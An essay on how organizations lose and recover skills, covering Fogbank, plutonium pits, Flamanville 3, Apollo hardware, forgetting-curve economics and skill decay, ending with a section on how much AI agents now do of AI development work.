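Some firms hope that digital tools will save the remaining teachers' time. JILPT found that 21.7% of manufacturers used them to help pass on skills. Of these, 41.7% made video manuals and 35.1% used AI (about 8% of all manufacturers surveyed). More than half of the users said the tools shortened training, and very few said they had little effect. However, these are managers' impressions, and the firms had chosen the tools themselves.

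### Did quality or safety suffer?

The surveys can't settle this because they recorded managers' opinions of how well skill transfer was going and didn't measure defects, accidents or abandoned processes. Managers may also have judged by different standards. In 2018, firms that considered skill transfer important were slightly more likely than the average firm to be dissatisfied with how it was going, perhaps because their skills were harder to pass on. The surveys also miss companies that closed, including any that closed because they had lost a skill.

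Mitsubishi Heavy Industries linked its training effort to accidents in 2002, when a cable snapped on a fighter aircraft and a passenger ship caught fire during construction. Its personnel manager thought that dividing skilled work into narrow specialties had taken the pleasure out of it. These accidents happened five years before the first of the postwar generation turned 60, so they can't show the effect of the retirements. They suggest that a company can lose skill while its veterans are still there, if younger workers' jobs are too narrow.

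Better evidence would come from tracking particular skills after the expert left. A metal products company that Kubota studied had lost much of its middle generation in layoffs, so it registered each skill it needed to preserve, named a teacher and a successor, and issued a certificate once the successor had learned it. Ten years later, such a company could use that register to check whether each certified successor still did the job, how many parts they had to scrap, and whether the company had automated the work, outsourced it or stopped doing it.

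## What happened when lost products had to be made again?

A certificate shows that a successor learned a skill while the veteran was still there to teach it. Making a product again after the veterans have left and the plant has closed is a harder test, and it provides the fourth and strongest level of evidence. The best-documented case is Fogbank, a material that the US weapons complex stopped making around 1989 and found it needed again in 2000.

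### How NNSA remade Fogbank

NNSA keeps the composition and purpose of Fogbank secret. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it from 1975 to 1989 for the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. Y-12 then shut the production building and later dismantled its equipment, keeping only a pilot plant that could make small amounts for tests.

In 2000 NNSA began a program to extend the life of the W76, which required new Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA by then no longer knew how to make the material because it had kept few records in the 1980s and almost all the expert staff had retired or left.

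NNSA saw the danger at the start. It listed Fogbank among the program's highest risks and made a plan with three safeguards:

- **A new plant**, open early enough to give staff two years to relearn the process before full production.
- **The old pilot plant**, where staff could practice on a small scale while builders finished the new one.
- **An alternative material**, easier to make than Fogbank, in case the relearning failed.

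It was a good plan, and NNSA carried out none of it properly.

NNSA planned the new plant's schedule backward from a March 2005 opening, with no allowance for delays. Y-12 hadn't built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, so its staff were out of practice at building plants as well as making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train operators and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and NNSA imposed stricter ones late in the project, which required more protection against earthquakes and bad weather. The manager of the W76 program couldn't settle the dispute because the people building the plant reported to someone else. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time left to relearn how to make Fogbank.

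Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to two other weapons, the W87 and the B61. NNSA paid for more work in 2004, and staff found that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. But they did less of this work than NNSA had planned.

NNSA dropped the alternative material in 2000 because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The better reasons were that Los Alamos's simulations at the time couldn't show that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and that the Navy preferred Fogbank for its record in nuclear tests.

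In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for all the laboratories and plants, and went back to the alternative material. It still finished the first warhead a year late, in September 2008.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of that went to fixing the production process. Another $23 million went to the alternative material, and $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant on standby, partly to maintain the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble. (The Washington Examiner essay counts the $23 million twice, by treating it as separate from the $69 million.) The total was about 2% of the program's cost, estimated at $3.1 billion in 2009. The year's delay probably mattered more to the Navy, which had to replace aging parts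 in old warheads while it waited.

### The impurity nobody had noticed

Engineers reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but their product was purer than the original, which contained an impurity that turned out to be essential. Los Alamos explained the problem in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009, and TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes the account.

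The new process included a cleaning step that removed more of this impurity than the old process had, which subtly changed the structure of the finished material. Once the engineers understood the cause, they worked out how much of the impurity Fogbank needed, added it on purpose, and monitored the amount.

The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known this either, not even in the tacit way a mechanic knows the feel of a crooked thread. Their process worked because the impurity happened to be there. Nobody could have put its role in a manual, and an interviewer using the critical decision method could have spent a week with the best operator at Y-12 without hearing about it.

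Yet Y-12 could make good Fogbank in 1989. Its success depended partly on something no employee understood, just as visitors to a working TEA laser copied the frame holding the capacitor without knowing why its position mattered. If Y-12 had never stopped production, its operators would probably have kept succeeding without knowing why. A change in the cleaning could still have spoiled a batch, but they could have compared it with a good one from the month before.

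A preservation program could still have helped. Stored samples of the old ingredients and the finished material, labeled with their origin, would have let chemists compare old with new. Interviews might have helped indirectly. The new team had production failures similar to some that the original makers had seen, so a veteran's account of an old bad batch might have shown the engineers where to look, though not what they would find. The pilot plant might also have exposed the problem years earlier if staff had run it continuously with the newly purified ingredient.

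The new makers of Fogbank now know something about it that the original makers didn't. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that remaking a weapon after a long break would be partly like reinventing it.

### Lost expertise or bad management?

Commentators drew different lessons from Fogbank. Walter Pincus of the Washington Post thought it showed every weakness that critics had found in the weapons complex, including a poorly trained workforce and old facilities. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) replied that poor planning and "managerial incompetence" at NNSA mattered at least as much. GAO's auditors also stressed management, and noted that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's.

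The plant opened around the spring of 2006, and NNSA was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, so relearning took about two years, the time NNSA had allowed in its original plan. If the plant had opened on time in March 2005, the same two years would have ended around March 2007, about six months before the deadline.

Both sides are right, since bad management made the warhead late and lost knowledge is why NNSA needed two years to relearn how to make a material it had once made routinely. The test is only rough, because an unhurried schedule would have put far fewer people on the problem than the Code Blue effort did, which would probably have lengthened the relearning, but fuller use of the pilot plant would probably have shortened it.

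NNSA denied that it had lost anything. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had never forgotten the recipe and had faced the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, which retirements made worse. This is true in a narrow sense, since engineers did rebuild the process from records. But the process they rebuilt made the wrong product, so NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank.

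NNSA also said the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product". It had a motive to say so, and nobody can check the claim with a nuclear test, the method the Navy originally valued. The W76 program did deliver its last refurbished warheads in 2018.

The argument was partly about money for new weapons. According to Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead had used Fogbank as evidence that the country couldn't keep refurbishing old designs forever. Nukewatch, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, concluded that NNSA had only needed to give Fogbank some emphasis. But NNSA gave Fogbank its highest level of emphasis in March 2007 and still missed its September deadline, because the engineers didn't yet know what was wrong.

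GAO's view of the management has held up well. It recommended that NNSA set realistic schedules with time for surprises, and that managers of new plants coordinate with managers of the weapons that depend on those plants. GAO eventually closed both recommendations as not implemented, and listed four later weapon programs with the same scheduling problem.

Like NASA's managers, NNSA had the relevant lesson on file and didn't act on it. Its first warhead refurbishment, of the W87, ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, partly because NNSA was restarting factories that had fallen out of use. In its review of the program, NNSA warned managers not to assume that "we did it before so we can do it again". NNSA had dropped the alternative to Fogbank in 2000 on that assumption. The review may have come too late to affect that choice, but NNSA didn't revisit the decision until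 2007.

NNSA found another solution for the B61 bomb, which was to reuse old material. It had found that it couldn't reuse an old plastic part under every condition the military had specified, so it spent $11 million trying to develop a better plastic, which it couldn't manufacture. It no longer made the original plastic either. The military solved the problem by dropping the requirement, which let NNSA take the old material out of other B61s that it was dismantling. An organization with enough spare parts can put off finding out whether it still knows how to make them until they run out.

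### Plutonium pits

Fogbank left few records behind. Plutonium pits left a great many, so they come closer to showing what a good archive is worth.

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits in the US stockpile between 1952 and 1989, when federal agents raided it over environmental crimes and production stopped. Workers boxed up its records, including laboratory notebooks, welding procedures, technical drawings and reports, and sent them to a vault in Denver. *Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes how Los Alamos got them back. Around 2000, Frank Gibbs, who had overseen the closure of Rocky Flats, sent a colleague, Joe Watts, to scan some of the reports. Most of the archive stayed in Denver until Los Alamos revived the effort in 2019. In August 2020 a team loaded archive material to go to New Mexico, according to the Department of Energy (2020). The department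 was also organizing records from closed plants at Mound in Ohio and Pinellas in Florida.

For 30 years after production stopped, the people who were supposed to make pits had only part of the archive. In 2020 Watts could quickly call up about a quarter of the technical reports electronically.

Los Alamos was planning a set of experiments that few people knew Rocky Flats had already carried out. Some former Rocky Flats employees who now worked at Los Alamos remembered them, and staff then found 29 useful documents within 20 minutes. The laboratory spent the $2.5 million for the experiments on something else. This is good evidence that staff used the records, but nobody would have looked for them if the former employees had not remembered the experiments. Once those employees have retired, newcomers will have to rely on a search tool such as Terrier.

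Nobody at Los Alamos thought the archive was enough to make a pit. Bob Putnam, who once ran pit manufacturing there, compared the task to recreating the Sistine Chapel from da Vinci's drawings, though it was Michelangelo who painted the ceiling. Watts thought the old reports were most useful to staff in their twenties, who had never learned to write procedures for a nuclear facility and could see how others had done it.

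Unlike Y-12, Los Alamos had the advantage of some people from Rocky Flats and a working plutonium facility, where staff had long handled the metal and made small numbers of pits for research. Between 2007 and 2011 it made about 30 pits for the W88, another submarine warhead, and then stopped. Production therefore restarted for the second time in October 2024, with the first W87-1 pit for the stockpile. In 2020 NNSA's target had been 30 pits a year by 2026, barely two years after that first pit.

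The cost of recovering pit production is hard to compare with Fogbank's. In 2023 GAO identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for making 80 pits a year at two sites. Most of that is for buildings and equipment, which NNSA would have needed even if every Rocky Flats machinist had stayed on. Old plants wear out and fall behind modern safety rules, so a high restart cost is weak evidence of how much knowledge an organization has lost.

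### Flamanville 3

France built reactors steadily for decades, then went 16 years without starting one. Construction of Civaux 2, the last of the old series, began in 1991. The state-owned utility EDF poured the first concrete for the next reactor, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, in December 2007. EDF expected construction to take about four and a half years and cost €3.3 billion. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, 12 years late, and by then put the cost at about €13.2 billion before interest.

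In 2019 Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, reported on the causes to EDF and the French finance minister. He found an unrealistic first estimate, weak project management, unfinished design studies when construction began, changing regulations, and a general loss of skills in the French nuclear industry. Unlike Y-12, EDF had stayed in operation, running 58 reactors with full records and a large engineering staff, but operating reactors doesn't keep people in practice at building them. Similarly, NNSA's retiring maintenance staff had never produced a warhead.

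The welds on the main steam pipes are the best example. EDF had promised the regulator that it would make these welds to a standard high enough to rule out a break, but it didn't properly pass this requirement on to the subcontractor that did the welding. In June 2019 the regulator made EDF redo eight welds that were very hard to reach, and EDF estimated the cost at €1.5 billion. The missing skill was partly the kind that Sims described, of passing work from one specialty to another, so skilled welders alone would not have prevented this.

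Two reactors of the same French design were built at Taishan, China. Construction began in 2009 and 2010, and they went into commercial operation in 2018 and 2019. They were also late, but each took about nine years, compared with 17 at Flamanville. The Chinese industry had been building reactors continuously, which supports the idea that practice made the difference. But Taishan's builders could also learn from early mistakes at Flamanville and at a sister plant in Finland, and they worked under a different regulator. Folz took Taishan as evidence that the design could be built, so the delays at Flamanville came mostly from the way France went about building it.

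### The F-1 engine and the Apollo heat shield

Jonathan Last's essay in the Washington Examiner compares Fogbank to the rockets that took astronauts to the moon. It quotes Rand Simberg, a former manager at the space contractor Rockwell, who said that most of the people who did that work were old or dead, and that "a lot of it was more art than science".

Paul Shawcross, of NASA's inspector general's office, pointed out that the drawings of the Saturn V moon rocket survive on microfilm, although many people believe NASA threw them away. He added that a federal archive in Georgia holds about 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents. Rocketdyne, which built the rocket's F-1 engines, even set up a "knowledge retention program" in the late 1960s to document production in case anyone wanted to restart it. Shawcross thought the obstacle to building the rocket again was finding suppliers for parts designed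 in the 1960s.

In 2012 and 2013, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took apart a stored F-1 engine, 3D-scanned its parts, and fired its gas generator, a small burner that drives the fuel pumps. They found that technicians had fitted each engine together by hand and made small adjustments that didn't appear on the drawings. The engineers could work out a good deal of this by studying the hardware, much as engineers at Sandia learn from old weapon parts.

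This was a limited success. The team showed that people too young to have seen a Saturn V fly could understand the F-1 engine and run a part of it, but it never built a new one. A company proposed a modern version with far fewer parts for a later NASA rocket, and NASA didn't take it up. Not rebuilding the original wasn't necessarily a sign of lost skill, since engineers who could make an engine more simply had little reason to copy thousands of hand welds.

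NASA remade Avcoat, the heat shield material on the Apollo capsules, which chars and wears away to carry off heat. The last Apollo capsule flew in 1975. When NASA was choosing a heat shield for the Orion capsule, it had Avcoat put back into production for trials, and selected it in 2009. John Kowal, who managed Orion's thermal protection, said the biggest challenge had been reviving the manufacturing technology so that the material performed as it had on Apollo.

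Orion first flew in 2014 with a heat shield made the Apollo way, in which technicians filled more than 300,000 honeycomb cells by hand. NASA then switched to large blocks of Avcoat, which were quicker to make. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight around the moon in 2022, charred material broke off the shield in more than 100 places. In 2024 NASA explained that gas had built up inside the Avcoat and cracked it, because the material wasn't permeable enough for the gas to escape. The problem hadn't appeared in ground tests because they heated the samples faster than the flight did.

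As with Fogbank, a property that engineers hadn't controlled closely enough turned out to matter. Unlike in the Fogbank case, though, NASA had changed how it built the shield and how the capsule returned through the atmosphere, so the Apollo engineers might have been just as surprised. Making an old material again doesn't provide experience of how it behaves in a new design.

### The cases side by side

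| Case | Gap | What survived | What was missing | Time and cost to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 19 years (1989–2008) | Some records; a pilot plant; almost none of the expert staff | The main plant; the role of the impurity, which nobody had ever known | 8 years from the decision to restart, about 2 of them in the new plant; $69 million over plan |
| Plutonium pits | 18 years to the first W88 pits (1989–2007); 13 more to the W87-1 pit (2011–2024) | A large archive, mostly in storage; a research-scale plant; some Rocky Flats staff | Production equipment; practice at making pits in quantity | Still building up in 2024; at least $18–24 billion for 80 pits a year, mostly for facilities |
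| Flamanville 3 | 16 years between construction starts (1991–2007) | Full records; 58 operating reactors and their staff | Practice at managing construction, at nuclear-grade welding and at passing on requirements | 17 years instead of about 4.5; about €13.2 billion instead of €3.3 billion |
| F-1 engine | About 40 years (1973–2013) | Drawings, production notes and whole engines | Suppliers; technicians' undocumented adjustments | About a year to take apart an engine and fire one component; no new engine |
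| Avcoat | More than 30 years (1975 to the late 2000s) | The formula and Apollo flight data | Manufacturing practice; knowledge of how blocks would behave in flight | First flight in 2014; unexpected damage in 2022; cost within Orion's budget |

The length of the gap doesn't predict how hard the recovery was. Flamanville had the shortest gap, the fullest records and by far the most experienced staff, but still went badly wrong. The new team's task probably matters more. NASA's engineers only had to run one component, while EDF had to coordinate thousands of people and hundreds of suppliers on a single site.

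Records alone didn't restore any of the five products, and every team that made its product again had to run trials and learn from bad results. But the records were still useful, because without them Y-12's engineers would have had no process to correct.

### Which restarts does nobody hear about?

These five cases are not a fair sample of restarts. GAO examined the W76 and the B61 because a congressional subcommittee asked it to after the W87 had gone badly, and it wrote about two of the technical problems that had most harmed cost and schedule. A plant that restarts an old process and makes good parts after three bad weeks will not appear in an audit or a newspaper.

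Selective reporting can greatly distort the evidence. Suppose manufacturers restart 100 dormant processes and 20 run badly late. Auditors and reporters write up 15 of those failures and two of the 80 successes. Someone who reads all 17 accounts will conclude that 88% of restarts run badly late, when the true figure is 20%.

Some failures also go unreported, because a company that can't remake a product may drop it, buy a substitute or change the design without telling anyone that it tried. NNSA might have done the same with Fogbank if the Navy had been willing to accept another material. Fogbank and the pits are on record partly because the government considered them too important to give up, which also made it willing to pay whatever recovery cost. A manufacturer with an ordinary product would often have stopped much sooner, so NNSA's eventual success doesn't mean most organizations would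 succeed.

GAO's later work gives some reason to think the trouble in the weapons complex is widespread. When it reviewed its 2009 recommendations, it reported continuing difficulties in building and modernizing facilities for virtually every material and component, including enriched uranium, high explosives, lithium and microelectronics. A GAO director told Congress in 2020 that the country hadn't made some of those explosives at scale since 1993. But the audits were mostly about construction, and auditors look for problems.

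NNSA could produce much better evidence from records it already has. Refurbishing a warhead means making hundreds of parts and materials, some of which the plants never stopped producing and others that nobody has made for decades. For each one, NNSA could list the years since the last production run, whether anyone who had done the work was still available, what documents existed, and how the time to the first good batch compared with the plan. Including the parts that gave no trouble would show how often restarts go smoothly. The list might also show whether having someone who has done the work before saves more time than having good documents. The reported cases can't separate these effects because Y-12 had so little of either.

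## How fast does skill fade, and what does it cost to keep it in use?

Shipyards and aircraft makers have long kept the kind of complete record that NNSA could still compile. They counted the labor hours spent on each ship or plane, including those built without problems. Economists have used these counts to estimate organizational forgetting, the decline in an organization's productivity or skill when it stops or slows a kind of work.

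### The model

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that the labor needed for each plane fell by about 20% every time a factory doubled the total number it had made. Wright's rule gives a plane from ten years ago as much weight as one from last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in 1990 by letting old experience wear away:

E(this month) = λ × E(last month) + q(last month)

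hours per unit = A × E^(−b)

E is the organization's stock of experience, measured in units of output, and q is the number of units it made. λ is the share of last month's stock that the organization retains. A is the hours the first unit takes, and b sets how steeply hours per unit fall as experience grows.

If production stops, q is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every month. After a year, 54% of the stock is left if λ is 95%, but only 3% if λ is 75%. The effect on cost also depends on b. With a b of 0.63, the estimate for the airliner discussed below, a factory with a λ of 95% would need about 47% more hours per plane after a year's stoppage, and one with a λ of 75% would need almost nine times as many hours as before.

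The model also implies that a factory making two planes a month and retaining 95% of its experience each month can never hold more than 2 ÷ 0.05, or 40 planes' worth, no matter how many it has made. If it closes for a year at that limit and then restarts at the old rate, it needs about two and a half years to get back to 36 planes' worth, because new experience fades too. If it ran at half speed for that year instead, it would retain 77% of its experience rather than 54%, and each plane would need 18% more hours rather than 47%.

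### Liberty ships and the L-1011

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested the model on Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. They estimated that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their experience each month. At that rate, a yard that stopped for a year would have kept between 3% and 14% of its experience.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives that showed what mix of ships each yard was making. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier ones and "may well be zero". César Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts Thompson's rate at 3% to 6% a month and concludes that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years.

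Changes in product mix can look like forgetting to an economist who doesn't know about them, because a yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours to build it. Unmeasured changes can also distort estimates of learning. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) showed that part of the yards' rising productivity came from new equipment and lower ship quality. An earlier draft (1997) measured quality at Calship, one of the largest yards, by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew, and found that output per worker rose as that chance rose.

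The best evidence for forgetting comes from the Lockheed L-1011, an airliner that sold so unevenly that yearly output ranged from 4 to 42 planes. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, obtained Lockheed's labor hours for nearly all of the 250 planes it made between 1970 and 1984. Labor hours per plane fell to a low of 226,000 for the 112th plane, about a sixth of the hours for the first, then rose to a second peak at the 181st plane in 1980.

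Wright's rule fits the first 112 planes well but the rest badly. Adding forgetting to the rule explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the rule alone did not. Benkard's preferred estimate is that Lockheed retained 96% of its experience each month, or 61% over a year. This estimate accounts for a shorter version of the plane, introduced in 1978, to which only about 70% of the earlier experience carried over. Without this adjustment, it would be slightly lower.

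Layoffs were the most likely cause. When orders recovered, Lockheed often couldn't rehire the workers it had laid off. Its union contract also gave senior employees first claim on vacancies, so one opening could lead up to ten people to change jobs, and Lockheed might have to retrain all of them.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, disagree. Two of them had analyzed costs at McDonnell Douglas, which made the MD-80 airliner, and they knew how often things other than forgetting disrupt an assembly line. According to Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011), they added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to the model. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines sometimes have parts pulled from unfinished planes to repair the ones they already own. With these additions, the model explained the MD-80's costs without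 organizational forgetting, and forgetting appeared to play a smaller role in the L-1011's costs.

The evidence on strikes is weaker. Costs rose only slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, but supervisors had kept working on the line and the strikers came back afterward. A factory that lays off a third of its staff for three years has neither advantage. Lockheed's records of parts shortages weren't available, so the L-1011 analysis had to use a substitute measure.

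The dispute is hard to settle because forgetting and parts shortages would both slow production at the same time. When output climbs after a slump, a factory has many new workers and its suppliers are also struggling to catch up. Benkard had only counts of planes and hours. Records of who did each job would help more, since parts shortages should slow veterans and newcomers alike, while forgetting should mostly slow the jobs that newcomers had taken over.

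### What staff turnover adds

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance trips for injured patients in Mississippi to follow each paramedic from job to job. They measured performance by the time from the call to arrival at a hospital, adjusting for the type of injury, location and time of day.

The companies retained about 70% of their experience each quarter, which leaves roughly 25% after a year. David and Brachet then separated the experience of paramedics who had stayed from that of paramedics who had left. The companies retained 77% of the stayers' experience each quarter, which leaves 35% after a year, but only 37% of the leavers' experience, which leaves about 2%. Turnover accounted for about 62% of the forgetting.

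Economists had earlier tried to account for turnover by adding hiring and departure rates to the model, with mixed results. This study shows that this approach can fail because two companies can each lose one paramedic in ten, but one may lose its veterans and the other its newest recruits.

Even at these rates, forgetting slows paramedics little, because experience doesn't make them much faster. A paramedic with 50% more experience finished a trip of about 36 minutes only 40 seconds sooner. At that rate, losing three-quarters of the experience would add two or three minutes. That could matter to a badly injured patient, but the effect is much smaller than in building an airliner, where experience had cut the hours by five-sixths. An employer therefore needs to know how much experience improves the work as well as how fast that experience fades.

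Losing one person can also make the remaining colleagues less effective. Schwab (2025), in *The Value of Specific Knowledge*, used military deployments to study this, because they remove doctors from their teams almost at random. When a primary care doctor left, the patients' care cost 3% to 5% more, mainly because they saw more specialists, with no visible benefit.

Employers can slow forgetting by building what they learn into equipment. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from ordinary practice and 13% of the gains from deliberate improvement projects. They lost less when they had put the knowledge into technology.

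| Work | Retained each month | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, first estimate | 75–85% | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | 94–97% by Hidalgo's account; possibly 100% | 48–69%; possibly 100% |
| L-1011, Benkard | 95–96% | 55–61% |
| Ambulance trips, David and Brachet | About 89% | 24% |
| Car parts, quality gains from practice | Under 99% | Under 84% |

The table mixes different measures, so it can't be used to rank industries by how fast they lose skill. For the same work, estimates of skill loss tend to be lower when the records are better, so an employer planning a pause should probably distrust the alarming 3% figure.

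### Which skills do individuals lose first?

Even people who stay in their jobs lose skills they don't use. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on skill decay. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed about as well as someone in the bottom tenth had before the break. People lost mental skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. David and Brachet cite older research that found instead that speed fades faster than accuracy, and that steps people must do in a fixed order fade most.

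Many of those experiments used people who had only just learned a task, so they probably overstate what a veteran with twenty years' practice would lose. In the laboratory study *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, volunteers practiced assembling and dismantling a machine for four to eight hours, then returned up to 114 days later. How much they had learned and how long they had been away explained 71% of the differences in how much they forgot.

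Surgeons provide better evidence of how skill fades in experienced people. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, studied US military doctors returning from combat deployments, which had interrupted their normal practice. In the first two months after a surgeon returned, 48% more patients than usual were readmitted to the hospital. The surgeons regained their earlier standard within six months. Obstetricians performed more cesarean sections for up to nine months, which suggests that the break had changed their judgment about when to operate and that this judgment was slower to recover.

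Airline pilots, who fly mostly on autopilot, are perhaps the closest earlier parallel to people who hand work over to AI. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight did worse on these mental tasks.

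Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues tested 66 airline pilots in 2010 and found that their hand-flying depended more on how much they had flown recently than on their total hours. US rules require airline pilots to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, but this legal minimum isn't evidence that three are enough. Takeoffs and landings also mainly exercise hand-flying, which Casner's pilots had mostly kept, and do little for the skills they were losing. Pilots could practice those cheaply in a simulator with the map switched off.

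Different skills need different amounts of practice to maintain. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that doubling a surgeon's recent operations cut readmissions by 17%, so each extra operation helps less than the last. A little regular practice is therefore likely to be worth the time it takes, particularly for people who would otherwise get none.

### Keep the submarine designers or hire new ones?

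Submarine design shows what it can cost to let a whole team go. Britain ordered its Astute attack submarines in 1997, long after it had designed the Vanguard class, which carries its nuclear missiles. The shipyard at Barrow had shrunk from 14,500 workers in 1990 to 5,800 in early 1995. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its technical staff and left more of the design to the contractor.

The contractor, BAE Systems, struggled with new computer design software and a shortage of experienced designers, and brought in help from Electric Boat, the American submarine builder. In 2003 the ministry agreed to pay another £430 million, while BAE absorbed £250 million. By 2009 the program was 57 months late, and the first three boats were £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget.

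Keeping 300 designers at work for ten years, at an assumed £100,000 each a year, would have cost Britain £300 million, about 22% of the overrun. That would have paid for itself if Britain was certain to need another submarine and lost skill caused more than about 22% of the overrun. If there was only a 50% chance of needing one, lost skill would need to have caused more than about 44%.

Nobody has measured that share. John Schank and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reviewed the program in 2011 and also blamed the way the ministry divided responsibility with the contractor. A realistic first budget would also have made the overrun smaller. But a fifth seems quite plausible, because BAE had to borrow another country's designers.

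Schank and colleagues considered the American version of this choice in 2007. Design work on the Virginia class was ending, and for the first time in about 50 years the US Navy had no new submarine to design next. It could let the design teams shrink and rebuild them later, pay for more designers than it needed, or start designing the next class early and spread the work over more years. They recommended either keeping the extra designers or starting the next class early.

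Starting early looks like the best choice when the Navy knows it will need the product, because the designers practice on real work and the money pays for a design as well as a team. Designers kept on the payroll without real design work would lose skill much as the surgeons did. The risk of starting early is that the requirements change and some of the work is wasted.

Keeping designers busy doesn't prevent weaknesses in the shipyards and suppliers that build their designs. The Columbia class, the next American missile submarine, had years of early design work, yet in 2024 the Navy expected the first boat to be 12 to 16 months late, partly because the bow section and turbine generators were late.

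In Benkard's model, Lockheed would have used about 13% fewer hours per plane if it had built the same number of L-1011s, all of one version, at 40 a year instead of 20. Concentrating production is cheaper if nobody will want the product again, but a government that expects to need submarines indefinitely has to pay for the slower schedule.

### Work that nobody can count in units

The economists' estimates all depend on an organization making many similar things. Lockheed made 250 airliners, enough to fit a curve. A navy may design one submarine class in twenty years, and weapon designers haven't had a nuclear test since 1992. One or two results are too few to estimate a monthly rate of forgetting, so the 95% figure for airliners is only a rough guide to such work and might be too high or too low.

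Counting hours can also hide a loss of quality. The Liberty shipyards looked more productive while some of their ships were becoming more likely to crack. An obstetrician who has lost some judgment may deliver as many babies as before, and the loss appears only in the rate of cesarean sections.

The problem is worse for people whose job is to find mistakes. An engineer who stops noticing subtle faults in the designs they check will probably finish each check sooner. Someone counting hours per design would conclude that the engineer was improving, perhaps for years, until one of those designs failed.

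## Are people losing the ability to run AI development?

Many engineers at AI laboratories now spend more of their day checking code than writing it. In May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Its share had been a few percent until early 2025. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock offering later put Claude's share of new code at over 90% (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*).

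### How much of the work do AI systems do?

Writing code is only part of making a new model. Staff also choose a huge collection of data, train the model on it using thousands of chips for weeks or months, and then train it further until it behaves as they want. The table splits the work into five jobs.

| Job | What it involves | What AI agents did by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a large training run alive | Watching the chips and software, and finding out quickly why a run has crashed | Watched runs and diagnosed faults |
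| Choosing data and training methods | Deciding what the model should learn from, and how | Ran experiments and designed some of them; people set the goals |
| Explaining odd behavior | Finding out why a model fails a test it should pass | Suggested what to try next, sometimes better than the researcher |
| Testing for danger | Checking whether a model could cause serious harm, and watching what agents do | Screened the evidence; people read a small part of it |
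| Deciding whether to release | Weighing the results and the risks | Helped gather the evidence; people decided |

Agents have gone furthest in the first job. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when an engineer would normally have needed two or three days. Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams there used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

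Agents choose training methods very well once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one in training. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't work as well on full-sized models.

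OpenAI reports that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. This is weak evidence that people do most of the planning, because a decision to drop a data source takes one sentence, while the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines.

Anthropic also tested how well Claude investigates problems such as a model's poor score on a test. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude that could see how the session ended preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had instead chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

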